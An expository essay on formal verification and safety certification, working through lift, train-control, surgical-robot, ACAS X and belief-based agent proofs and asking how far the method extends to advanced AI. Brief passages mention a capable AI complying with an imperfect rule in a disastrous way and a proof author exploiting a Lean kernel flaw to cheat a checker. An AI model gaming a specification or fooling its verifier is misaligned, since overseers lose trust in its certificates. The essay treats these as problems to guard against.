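# Certifying Safety Properties Without a Formal Account of Human Goals

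## What it means to certify a property

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, usually a program or a computer-controlled machine, meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to train control, aircraft software, chips and operating-system kernels. They did so without first writing down everything that passengers or users want, and nobody has a formal account of human goals. Researchers disagree about whether the method can carry over to advanced AI systems, which operate in far more open environments than a railway and whose inner workings are produced by training rather than written by a programmer.

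A passenger lift illustrates the ideas central to the disagreement. Its builders want a guarantee that the door is never open while the car moves.

### Properties and objectives

The lift's state at each moment includes whether the door is open, whether the car is moving and which buttons are lit. A history is the endless sequence of states that the lift passes through. If someone switches the lift off, its last state repeats forever. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property as a set of histories. The lift's property, φ, contains every history in which the car never moves while the door is open. A lift has this property when every history it can produce is in φ.

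An objective is a ranking or score over outcomes. Here it would be a function U that gives each whole history a number:

φ : histories → {allowed, forbidden}

U : histories → numbers, where U(h) > U(h′) means that h is the better history

U might increase as waits get shorter and decrease as the electricity bill rises. A full account of what the tenants want from their lift would be a function like this, and it would have to specify how many seconds of waiting are worth a kilowatt-hour. φ doesn't specify this trade-off, so an impatient tenant and a thrifty one can both agree to it even if they rank the allowed histories in opposite orders.

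Properties and objectives are related. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) treats a yes-or-no property as a scoring function with only two values. Anyone who has an objective U can get a property φ from it by fixing a cut-off c and allowing only the histories h with U(h) ≥ c. But U cannot be recovered from φ alone, because infinitely many objectives are compatible with φ. *From boolean to quantitative notions of correctness* (Henzinger, 2010) points out that among systems that grant every request, people prefer those that grant requests quickly or issue few unnecessary grants, and a yes-or-no verdict leaves that preference out. Machine learning designers, by contrast, typically express what they want as a reward or cost function. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) says the field has to address this mismatch with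 formal methods.

Some yes-or-no requirements fall outside the definition because they depend on how several histories compare. For example, a single history isn't enough to determine whether a program leaks a secret, because that depends on whether the program's visible behaviour would have differed if the secret had been different.

### The form of a certificate

A certificate is evidence that a system has a property, in a form that someone other than its author can check. The claim always has the same shape:

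system S, in environment model M, under assumptions A, satisfies φ

M is the mathematical description of the surroundings that the proof relies on, which writers on guaranteed safe AI call the world model. A is the set of assumptions behind the proof. Seshia and colleagues describe a procedure in which a verifier takes the system, the environment model and the property, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the verifier usually also gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates φ. Some tools also supply a proof when the answer is yes.

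The lift's environment includes its passengers, but M doesn't need to contain a theory of them. Engineers usually let the environment do anything within stated limits, including things that never happen in reality, so M can allow passengers to press any button at any time and in any order. A proof that covers all possible button presses also covers those of people whose goals nobody has studied. This approach accounts for much of the success of verification without an account of human goals. Seshia and colleagues doubt that it works for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter, and a model that lets other drivers do almost anything will produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful.

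Assumptions connect the proof to the physical lift. The controller reads a door sensor, so A has to include the assumption that the sensor reads "closed" only when the door is closed. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the purpose of specifying the environment separately is to make such assumptions explicit. Van Lamsweerde's running example in *From Worlds to Machines*, a car with an automatic handbrake, shows what happens when an assumption is false. The designers want the brake to release when the driver wants to start. The software releases it when the engine speed rises, and the argument linking the two assumes that engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake can release when nobody intends to drive away, even though the software meets its specification.

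### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use different methods to prove different kinds of properties. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The door is never open while the car moves" is a safety property, and "the lift eventually answers every call" is a liveness property. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

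Alpern and Schneider's definitions make this exact:

- P is a safety property if, for every history h outside P, there is a moment i such that no continuation of the first i states of h lies in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch of behaviour has at least one continuation that lies in P.

Every violation of a safety property has a first bad moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Someone watching the lift can therefore see a breach of φ as soon as it occurs, whereas waiting an hour for the lift doesn't show that it will never come.

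Adding a deadline can make a response requirement a safety property. "The lift answers every call within five minutes" is one, because a stopwatch will show any breach. By contrast, Henzinger and colleagues show that no finite observation can refute a claim that the average response time over an infinite history is at least, or at most, a given value.

"Safety" in this sense describes a property's logical form. "The lift never stops at the third floor" is a safety property even though violating it endangers no one. Alpern and Schneider require only that the "bad thing" happen at an identifiable point. They also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a verifier can always split the work into finding an invariant for the safety part and showing, for the liveness part, that the system keeps getting closer to what the property requires.

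### Proving the lift's property

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the lift's controller has four commands:

- Open the door, but only when the car is still.
- Close the door.
- Start the car, but only when the door is closed.
- Stop the car.

Let the invariant I be "the door is closed or the car is still". The proof takes four lines:

1. At the start the door is closed and the car is still, so I holds.
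2. After "close" the door is closed, and after "stop" the car is still, so I holds after either.
3. "Open" happens only with the car still and leaves it still. "Start" happens only with the door closed and leaves it closed. So I holds after either.
4. Therefore I holds in every state of every history, and I rules out an open door with a moving car.

The argument covers infinitely many histories, which no number of test rides could do. It also makes the easily missed assumption that the lift carries out each command, including its check, as one indivisible step. Suppose instead that separate processors run the door and the motor. The door processor checks that the car is still, but before it opens the door, the motor processor checks that the door is closed. Both checks pass, so the door opens and the car starts moving.

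Mistakes of this kind led Lamport to look for proofs, because several processes can interleave in too many ways to test exhaustively. In his opening example, one process puts messages into a buffer while another takes them out. There too he assumes that reading and setting a shared variable are indivisible operations, and he must also show that no step of one process invalidates a condition the other relies on.

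### Usefulness and the choice of property

Under the invariant φ, a lift must never move with its door open. A lift that never moves at all satisfies φ, and so does one that loses power and sticks between floors with its door shut and people inside. The lift needs a further requirement to be useful, such as a five-minute deadline for answering calls, but that requirement can conflict with φ. If the door jams open, the lift cannot answer a call without violating φ.

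André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who verifies train and robot controllers, described a milder case to Muehlhauser in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*. His group had proved that a ground robot would avoid collisions with moving obstacles, but the postdocs who tried the controller were frustrated because it avoided narrow doorways. This was correct under its model, which let obstacles move anywhere, so one might race around a corner the robot couldn't see past. The group's industrial partners did not find the controller too cautious for their intended use.

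Platzer distinguishes verification, "did I build the system right?", from validation, "did I build the right system?" The lift passes the first test and fails the second, because φ is slightly wrong. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) requires a device that stops a lift from setting off unless all landing doors are shut and locked, but it allows landing movements with the doors open in specified zones if the levelling speed is controlled. A better property would forbid the car from moving with an open door except inside the landing zone and below a set speed. Nobody could have discovered the need for that exception from the four-line proof without knowing how lifts come to rest at a floor and how people get in and out of them. The corrected property is far from an account of what passengers want, but choosing it took some knowledge of what they need.

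### What a certificate leaves to trust

A valid proof can mislead if its specification is wrong. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything in which an error could have that effect: the specification, the assumptions, the proof checker, and any unproved hardware or code. They try to keep it small. Johann Schumann, who works on software reliability at NASA, explained the standard trick to Muehlhauser in *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking an answer takes only multiplication, so a small verified checker can catch the errors of a large unverified program. Likewise, nobody has to trust a theorem prover with tens of thousands of lines of code if a small checker checks each proof it produces. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies the argument to language models. They may write nonsense, but the checker will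 reject any invalid proof, and they will have to try again. Schumann says the practical bottleneck is the formulas that people have to write and trust. In his experience, a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug.

Proof checkers have bugs too. Lean (2026), a widely used checker, released a fix on 22 July for a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Six days later, another Lean release fixed a flaw that Ramana Kumar had found. Each flaw allowed a malicious program to make the kernel, the core that checks proofs, accept a proof of "False", from which anything follows. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes the second flaw to the implementation, not the underlying theory, and records a fix within an hour of the report. A repository that exploited this flaw had also passed a week-old version of nanoda,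 the main external checker. Exploiting the flaw requires bypassing Lean's ordinary front end, so it matters mainly when the author of a proof may be trying to cheat.

Unproved code is a more ordinary source of trouble. In *Who watches the watchers*, automated testing of a compression program with a correctness proof in Lean found two bugs, both outside the proved code. One was a memory overflow in the runtime that every Lean program uses. The other let a crafted file halt the program, and it was in a part for which nobody had written a specification.

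A checker is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects a system that has it. An inspector who takes each lift on ten thousand test trips, and rejects it only if he sees the door open in motion, is complete but not sound, because a fault could first appear on the next trip. A stricter inspector who approves only controllers with exactly the four commands above is sound, by the invariant proof, but not complete. He would reject a lift whose door has been welded shut, even though it satisfies φ with no checks at all. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no automatic checker for programs in general can be sound, complete and certain to finish. People who certify for safety usually give up completeness and accept that they will reject some systems that have the property.

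### Six answers for advanced AI

People have given six different answers to whether certificates of this form could cover advanced AI while leaving human goals unstated. Safety engineers think they could, since their practice is to list the ways a system might hurt people and rule out each one. Some researchers would verify that an agent acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests as a way to avoid modelling the real environment. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want a proof that a system keeps harm within a stated bound, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Sceptics such as Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, reply that the real obstacles are neural networks too large to reason about and a world that people only partly understand. Others object that if a rule doesn't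 fully capture human values, a capable system will have some disastrous way of complying with it. And some would concentrate on certifying that people can still stop, change or replace the system.

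## Engineers rule out each hazard and leave the goal unstated

Safety engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent. Rail passengers disagree about how much an early arrival is worth, but almost all of them want to avoid hitting the train in front. Engineers can write a specification that forbids this collision and prove that the controller meets it, while leaving the timetable, fares and smoothness of the ride to other people. Their best argument for treating advanced AI the same way is their record with trains, surgical robots and aircraft, where proofs have exposed some errors that testing had missed.

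### From hazards to requirements

A hazard is a state that can lead to an accident when other conditions are unfavourable, such as a train moving too fast to stop before the next one. Engineers look for hazards by building fault trees, where they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also use failure modes and effects analysis, where they work out what would happen if each component failed. They then grade the hazards by severity and likelihood, and for each one that matters they write a requirement that excludes it or makes it rare enough.

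Quite different hazards can lead to the same requirement. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, use one formula for several of them:

p ≥ e → v ≤ d

Here p is the train's position, v its speed, e a point further along the track and d the highest speed allowed from that point on. If another train or an open gate lies beyond e, d is zero. If a bridge or tunnel starts there, d is its speed limit. The formula also covers high-speed trains that have to slow down in a tunnel as they pass a freight train with a pressure-sensitive load.

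Mistakes in a list of hazards tend to affect only the hazards involved. If engineers forget the freight train, its load is at risk, but the protection against collisions still holds, and they can add the missing requirement later. By contrast, a wrong weight in an overall score can affect every decision based on the score.

People forget hazards, though, and sometimes learn of them from accidents. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, although both carried a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. One crew obeyed its system and descended. The other crew's system told it to climb, but it followed the air traffic controller, who had told it to descend. International rules now require pilots to follow the onboard system when it conflicts with the controller. Schumann, the NASA researcher, told Muehlhauser that the "system" in this accident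 included the pilots, the airline and an understaffed control centre. He considers modelling human behaviour in such mixed systems a big unsolved problem.

### Proof as evidence in aviation

Aviation regulators have built the hazard-by-hazard approach into certification. Engineers classify each possible failure by its effect, from catastrophic down to none. For airliners, they must show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which by convention means less than one in a billion per flight hour. Software developers then follow DO-178C, a standard with five levels that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. Level A covers software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure, and developers must show that they have met 71 objectives. Level D has 26 objectives, and Level E, which covers software with no effect on safety, has none.

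The items cover things like whether the requirements are accurate and consistent, whether the code complies with them, and how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. None of them measures how good a flight is overall. Software that gives a bumpy and wasteful flight can pass if it meets its requirements, though airlines have their own reasons not to buy it.

DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets developers use proofs instead of reviews or tests as evidence for some of these items. They have to write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, use a sound method and justify every assumption. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary, because a proof about a program does not establish how the hardware will run it. Schumann likewise says that proving a program never overruns its memory buffers can reduce testing but not eliminate it, and that software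 in operation needs monitoring too.

Parts of industry already work this way. Schumann mentions that Airbus uses formal analysis to develop safety-critical aircraft software, and that the automatic train control on Line 14 of the Paris Metro was developed with B, a formal method. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) reports that several studies at the avionics company Rockwell Collins confirmed the benefits of formal verification in designing flight-critical systems. But neither DO-178C nor DO-333 supplies a list of hazards, so even a flawless proof under DO-333 won't cover a hazard that the hazard analysis missed.

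### When a train must brake

European countries are introducing the European Train Control System (ETCS) so that trains can cross borders without interruption. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (2010) explains that on-board equipment supervises the train's speed and distance with data from trackside devices and radio. In the version that Platzer and Quesel studied, a radio control centre gives each train a movement authority, a stretch of track reserved for that train. If these stretches never overlap and no train leaves its own, no two trains can collide. Platzer and Quesel can therefore limit their proof to a single train and the end of its authority.

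Let x be the distance to that end and v the train's speed. The brakes can slow the train by b metres per second every second, the engine can speed it up by at most A, and the controller decides again at least every ε seconds. Suppose v = 40 m/s (144 km/h), b = 0.8 m/s², A = 0.4 m/s² and ε = 1 s. How much track must be left for the controller to let the train accelerate?

1. Braking from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the train needs v²/(2b) to stop. That is 1,000 m.
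2. If the controller permits acceleration, the train may accelerate at A until the next decision. In that time it covers Aε²/2 + εv, or 40.2 m, and reaches a speed of v + Aε, or 40.4 m/s.
3. From there it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop, or 1,020.1 m. Multiplied out, this is v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).
4. The distances in steps 2 and 3 add up to the track it needs:

SB = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) = 1,060.3 m

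Platzer and Quesel use SB for the remaining distance at which the train must start braking. If at least SB is left, the controller may choose any acceleration from −b to A. Otherwise, it must brake fully.

A controller that left out the extra 60.3 m and used only the braking distance of 1,000 m would let the train accelerate with 1,001 m left. One second later the train would need 1,020.1 m to stop and have only 960.8 m, so it would pass the end of its authority at nearly 10 m/s.

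To show that the rule works for a whole journey, and not just for one decision, take as the invariant

v² ≤ 2bx

which means that the train can still stop in time. The proof resembles the one for the lift:

1. The train starts in a state where the inequality holds. This is an assumption.
2. While the train brakes at b, v² and 2bx both fall at the rate 2bv, so the inequality continues to hold.
3. If the train has at least SB left, the inequality still holds after ε seconds of acceleration at A, by the derivation above. A lower acceleration or a shorter interval leaves more room.
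4. Since v² is never negative, x is never negative either. The train never passes the end of its authority.

This argument barely restricts how people run the railway. With 5 km left, the train may accelerate, coast or brake gently, and it may switch between these every second. Operators can run the tightest timetable the track allows or save electricity. Platzer and Quesel left the choice of acceleration open in their model so that their proof would also cover controllers that optimise speed or energy use.

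### A logic for moving machines

The lift changed state in separate steps. A train's speed changes continuously while its controller acts at intervals, and computer scientists call a system that mixes the two a hybrid system. Platzer developed differential dynamic logic to prove properties of such systems. Its programs can contain differential equations alongside ordinary commands. A simplified program for the train is:

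( a := ∗ ; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A) ; if x < SB then a := −b ; t := 0 ; {x′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )∗

The first two commands pick an arbitrary acceleration and discard any choice outside the train's limits. The third applies the brakes if too little track is left. After the clock t resets to zero, the equations in braces describe the train's motion for at most ε seconds, without letting it roll backwards. The last symbol means that the cycle repeats any number of times.

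For a program α, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run. The equations can stop at any moment, so "after every run" takes in every moment of the journey. For positive b, A and ε, the result of the last section becomes:

v² ≤ 2bx → [train] x ≥ 0

Platzer and Quesel proved a fuller version, with radio messages and speed limits, in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for this logic. They kept b, A and ε as letters, so one proof covers every combination of values. They also used the ⟨α⟩ form to prove that a train can reach any point on the track if the trains ahead move on. A rule that trains could satisfy only by all staying parked would fail this check.

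The logic grew partly out of a flawed model of ETCS that someone showed Platzer while he was starting his doctorate. The point to start braking came from a few simulations, and a slightly higher speed caused a collision in the model, he told Muehlhauser. Suppose the designers of the train above fix the braking point at 1,060.3 m because that works at 40 m/s. At 42 m/s the formula gives 1,165.8 m, so a train that starts braking at 1,060.3 m passes the end of its authority at about 8 m/s.

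Platzer and Quesel's own first model, taken from the official informal specification, was also unsafe. The specification stated neither the constraint on SB nor the rule that the control centre must not move the end of an authority closer to a train that is relying on it. That rule is needed because no train can stop instantly. They proved that both constraints are exact. Any SB that breaks the first leads to a counterexample, and if radio messages can get lost, so does any change of authority that breaks the second.

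We still have to trust b. If the rails are icier than the model allows, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the train. Platzer and Quesel extended the proof to cover disturbances such as wind and friction, and Symbolaris' *Case Study* lists a later proof by Platzer's group for trains with air pressure brakes.

KeYmaera has had many other applications, including lane controllers for motorway traffic, roundabout manoeuvres for aircraft and a distributed lift controller (*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, 2012). Its successor, KeYmaera X, has a much smaller trusted base, which is the code that must be correct for a verdict to be reliable. According to Creighton (2018), in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, the trusted base shrank from some 66,000 lines to about 2,000.

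### Two flaws in a surgical robot

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) analyses a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. Before the operation, the surgeon uses flat boundaries to mark out the volume where the tool is allowed. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together during the operation. The tool moves freely in the middle of the volume, meets growing resistance within a distance D of a boundary, and should stop at the boundary.

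The safety property is that the tool stays on the permitted side of every boundary. If boundary i passes through the point rᵢ and the unit vector nᵢ points into the permitted volume, a tool at position p has to satisfy

(p − rᵢ) · nᵢ ≥ 0

The formula contains nothing about tumours, or about what makes an operation successful. The surgeon's intentions enter only through the placing of the boundaries.

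The robot's developers had tested it on a cadaver, but the formal analysis still found two flaws. The first, as with the train, involved delay. The computer needs up to 18.2 milliseconds to react, and the algorithm responded to the tool's current position without accounting for where it was heading. A fast enough movement could cross the whole resistance zone between two decisions. Whether this would happen in practice depends on D and the robot's top speed.

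The second flaw appeared where two boundaries meet at an acute angle. The algorithm held the tool back from a boundary by subtracting the part of the tool's velocity that pointed at it, which amounts to pushing the tool away from that boundary. At an acute corner, this push points partly towards the other boundary and can send the tool through it. The designers had noticed that the calculation behaved irregularly at acute angles but did not know whether this mattered.

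Kouskoulas and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to predict the tool's path over the next interval. When it has to intervene, it now multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between zero and one. This slows the tool without changing its direction, so protecting one boundary can no longer send the tool across another. Their machine-checked proof covers any number of boundaries at any angles, which no cadaver study could have done. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes. However, it assumes that one factor in the robot's response to force is constant, although that factor varies in the real machine. It also does not establish that the surgeon has put the boundaries in the right places.

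### Aircraft that cannot stop

An airliner can't avoid a hazard by stopping, as a train or a surgical tool can. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots of an imminent collision and tell them how fast to climb or descend. Its advice comes from a very large table of scores. To build the table, designers assigned a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each interruption of the pilot, then had a computer find the advice with the best expected score. ACAS X therefore has an objective, which makes it a good test of whether engineers can certify a system without relying on its objective.

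Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used only the property that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They could not verify the table directly because of its size, so they worked in three steps:

1. For each piece of advice they described a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice prevents a near collision. After "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", for example, the least that an obedient pilot can do is accelerate upwards at a quarter of g until reaching that rate. Every permitted flight path lies on or above this one, so another aircraft that stays far enough below it, or to the side, is safe.
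2. They proved in KeYmaera that if the encounter starts in a safe region and every new piece of advice satisfies its own region, no near collision ever happens.
3. They compared the regions with the advice in the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points.

The theorem assumes that the sensors are exact, the pilot obeys, neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and rate of climb.

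With a three-second delay for the pilot's reaction, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, meaning that the table gave advice outside its safe region although some other advice would have been inside. The remaining 97.7% include points where none of the available advice met the condition, so they were not all safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives separate figures for the roughly 196 billion states in which no advice was already in force. About 15 billion of these were counterexamples, and between 10 and 13 billion more had no provably safe advice.

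In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They close at 200 feet per second and pass each other after 20 seconds. Without intervention, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 feet above the other. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off after gaining about 68 feet, while the other aircraft descends to about 100 feet above the first one's starting altitude, so they pass about 32 feet apart.

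Many of the counterexamples were less alarming than this. ACAS X can give new advice every second, and it often waits before disturbing the pilot. When Jeannin and colleagues counted a state as acceptable if later advice could still correct it, the number of counterexamples fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and strongly the pilot reacts. The developers also found the "do not climb" problem independently, by simulation. But other counterexamples led to design changes, including better estimates of when two aircraft will meet.

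Only the second of the three steps is a proof about all encounters within the model. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison with the table a thorough test, not a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between grid points and they had no guarantee for the interpolated values. The assumption that the intruder flies straight is also strong. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relaxed it in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that from suitable starting positions the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the second does within a limit on acceleration. Some limit is necessary because no pilot can be guaranteed an escape from a more agile aircraft.

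This work is useful for advanced AI because the safe regions do not depend on how the advice was produced. Jeannin and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for other systems produced by optimisation or machine learning. They also propose checking the table's preferred advice against the safe regions during flight and replacing it if it fails. The system would then use the scores to choose among the safe options, so an error in the scores could make a flight less pleasant without causing a collision.

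### Levitt and Platzer on robots in the open

Levitt argued in 1999 that robots would need values as well as control rules, and Muehlhauser put this argument to Platzer in their 2014 interview. According to Levitt, a conventional robot depends on models of everything relevant that could happen, which nobody can supply for roads and homes. Because it may be impractical or even dangerous for a robot to halt whenever something unexpected happens, he concluded that it must compare the possible outcomes of its actions by their value. Levitt thought this was manageable because designers could set the values in advance for a fairly small number of classes, such as roads, traffic signals, humans and animals.

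Platzer agreed that robots face uncertainty and that decision theory might help them, but he rejected the argument. A robot that compares outcomes needs models of its initial beliefs, of how its perceptions change them, and of how undesirable each action is in each state. He called the argument that "the cure to using models is to use more models" inconclusive. He also doubted that the values were easy to set. Everyone working on ACAS X agreed that avoiding collisions came first, yet he had seen years of skilled work produce an interim version that was "optimal" by its scores but that nobody would have wanted. Because weighing outcomes takes time, he wants robots to have safe responses verified beforehand.

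Platzer has the stronger argument about the need for models. His group's proofs for ground robots also needed a model, but a modest one that limits how fast an obstacle can move and assigns no probabilities to where it will go. A robot that maximises expected value would need those probabilities and also a scale of values.

Levitt's remark about halting is harder to answer. The engineers' method works best when the machine always has some action that keeps it safe, as a train has its brakes. In the billions of ACAS X states where no advice was provably safe, the table's scores can still help the pilot choose, but the safety property can't, because it doesn't distinguish a likely collision from an unlikely one. Engineers can accept this part of Levitt's argument without conceding much, since a ranking for such emergencies only has to compare accidents by their probability and severity, and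 can leave out punctuality, comfort and nearly everything else that people want from a flight.

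## Checking what an agent chooses, given what it believes

The proofs for trains, surgical robots and aircraft all need a description of the physical world, such as how hard a train can brake or how sharply another aircraft can turn. Nobody can write a full description for a robot that searches collapsed buildings. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) therefore propose proving something weaker, that a machine never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They treat the accuracy of its beliefs as a separate problem.

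Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, write the change in temporal logic, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and B means "the agent believes that":

□ ¬bad becomes □ B ¬bad

Engineers need a model of the world to check the first formula, but the second concerns only the contents of a computer's memory, which another program can inspect.

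### A small decision-maker on top

The approach is for machines built in layers. The sensors and motors are at the bottom. Ordinary control software, such as an autopilot, runs above them. The agent, a fairly small program that makes the major choices, is at the top. Once the agent has picked a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent steps in again only if something unexpected happens or a new decision is due. Engineers test the hardware in the field, analyse the control software with mathematics and simulation, and reserve formal verification for the agent.

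The agent's program contains explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in a list, such as "thruster x is broken". A goal is a state to reach, such as "at the speed limit", so it is much simpler than an objective that ranks all outcomes. A plan is a rule for reaching a goal or reacting to an event. Webster, Cameron and colleagues stress in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that these words are metaphors and don't imply that the program has beliefs in the human sense.

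Software between the sensors and the agent turns measurements into beliefs. On a satellite that Dennis and colleagues studied, when the fuel pressure drops below a threshold, this software adds the belief that a thruster is broken. The agent never receives the pressure reading, which keeps the number of different situations it can face small enough to check them all.

Programmers write the agent in a language such as Gwendolen, which runs on Java. A model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) explores every possible run of the program and reports any that violate the required property. AJPF checks the same code that the agent will use in operation, so no error can arise from a mismatch between the program and a model of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends using Gwendolen with AJPF for this reason.

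### One rule and one formula

Dennis and colleagues' cruise control for a car has a goal of driving at the speed limit. One of its plans, slightly simplified, is:

+!at_speed_limit : { B can_accelerate } ← accelerate, wait

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of the goal "at the speed limit". The braces contain the guard, a condition that must hold before the plan can run. The actions follow the arrow. A separate rule tells the agent to believe "can accelerate" when it believes "safe" and does not believe that the driver is pressing either pedal. The property to check is

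□ ( A accelerate → B safe )

where A means "the agent performs the action". In words, whenever the car accelerates, the agent believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

The check goes as follows:

1. The engineers read through the code to find every belief that can arrive from outside. There are four: "safe", "at speed limit", "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes". Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations.
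2. AJPF runs the program. Each time the car acts, AJPF splits the run into branches and tries every combination.
3. On every branch it checks the formula. If the car ever accelerates without the belief "safe", AJPF returns that run as a counterexample.
4. When a branch reaches a state that AJPF has already explored, it goes no further. The check ends when no new states are left.

Dennis and colleagues include even strange combinations of inputs, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, partly because a faulty sensor could report both. They need no theory of drivers or traffic, because the program has to behave correctly whatever it receives.

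The formula holds because only two plans make the car accelerate, and both have "safe" in their guards. Errors are harder to spot in larger programs. Dennis's later overview, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a small example of a robot with two rules. One tells it to stop if there is an obstacle, and the other to follow the path if there is a path. Each rule is sensible, but if the second has priority, the robot will drive on when it detects both an obstacle and a path. Dennis finds that errors like this, where several things happen at once, are typical of those the method uncovers.

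The check shares a weakness with the lift's proof. To keep the search small, it gives the agent new perceptions only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time. In a real car, the gap could close while the program is still working through its rules, and the car would then accelerate based on an outdated belief.

The agent also needs a definition of "safe". Dennis and colleagues took theirs from a KeYmaera proof about following distances, which resembles the one for trains. That proof shows that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate only at a safe distance. The AJPF check shows that this program accelerates only when it believes it is at a safe distance. To combine the two results, they assume that the calculation of "safe" is correct.

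### An aircraft with two fuel levels

Webster and colleagues applied the method to an agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft from one airport to another. They wrote 23 properties, most based on the UK's Rules of the Air or on interviews with experts about good airmanship. One is that if the agent believes the aircraft is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi. Another is that the agent keeps checking the collision sensor while the aircraft is in the air.

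The most revealing property looked like housekeeping. It required the agent to delete each belief about the fuel level eventually:

□ ( B fuel level is L → ◇ ¬B fuel level is L )

Here ◇ means "at some moment, now or later". AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The agent received three fuel reports per flight but deleted only two, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route it had too little fuel for. The simulated flights had not exposed the bug because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. Webster and colleagues added the missing deletion to one plan and reran the check, which explored 365 states in just under two hours and found no error.

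Two hours is a long time to check 365 states, and the satellite example shows how quickly the work can grow. With thrusters that never failed, Dennis and colleagues needed 10 seconds and 33 states to check that the agent would eventually believe it was holding its position, provided its planning and manoeuvres succeeded. When any of the three thrusters could fail, a similar check took nearly 79 minutes and 16,609 states. The researchers call the technology's slowness their most urgent problem. Fisher's answer, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, is to keep the agent as small as possible and leave planning to separate modules, so that the agent only chooses between the plans they offer.

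### Why judge the choice and not the result

Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for certifying decisions. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. We also already judge people by their decisions. If someone considers all the available information and competently makes the safest choice they can see, we call their behaviour safe, even if it turns out badly.

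Safety cases for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can prove the equivalent claim about an agent instead of assuming it.

The method also distinguishes two kinds of failure. An accident reflects poor information if the agent did not believe its choice was dangerous, and faulty decision-making if it did. Fisher and colleagues consider the second kind more serious, since few safeguards would protect people from a robot that harms them knowingly.

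### Harm that the agent does not foresee

However, an agent certified this way can still cause harm through ignorance. Fisher and colleagues proved that a rescue robot believes it can leave an area only if it believes it has found someone or that the area is empty. If a survivor lies under rubble where the sensors can't detect them, the robot leaves and the property still holds. Fisher and colleagues accept this because the robot made the best decision it could with the information it had.

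The comparison with people is less favourable here than they suggest, because we also blame people for failing to look. A driver who changes lane without checking the mirror can't excuse herself by saying that she believed the lane was clear. Some belief-based properties do cover negligence, such as the requirement that the aircraft's agent keep consulting its collision sensor. The property "the agent never believes that it is unsafe" is true even of an agent with no information. "The agent accelerates only if it believes that it is safe" is stricter, because missing information then prevents the action. Engineers should prefer the second form wherever the machine can safely wait.

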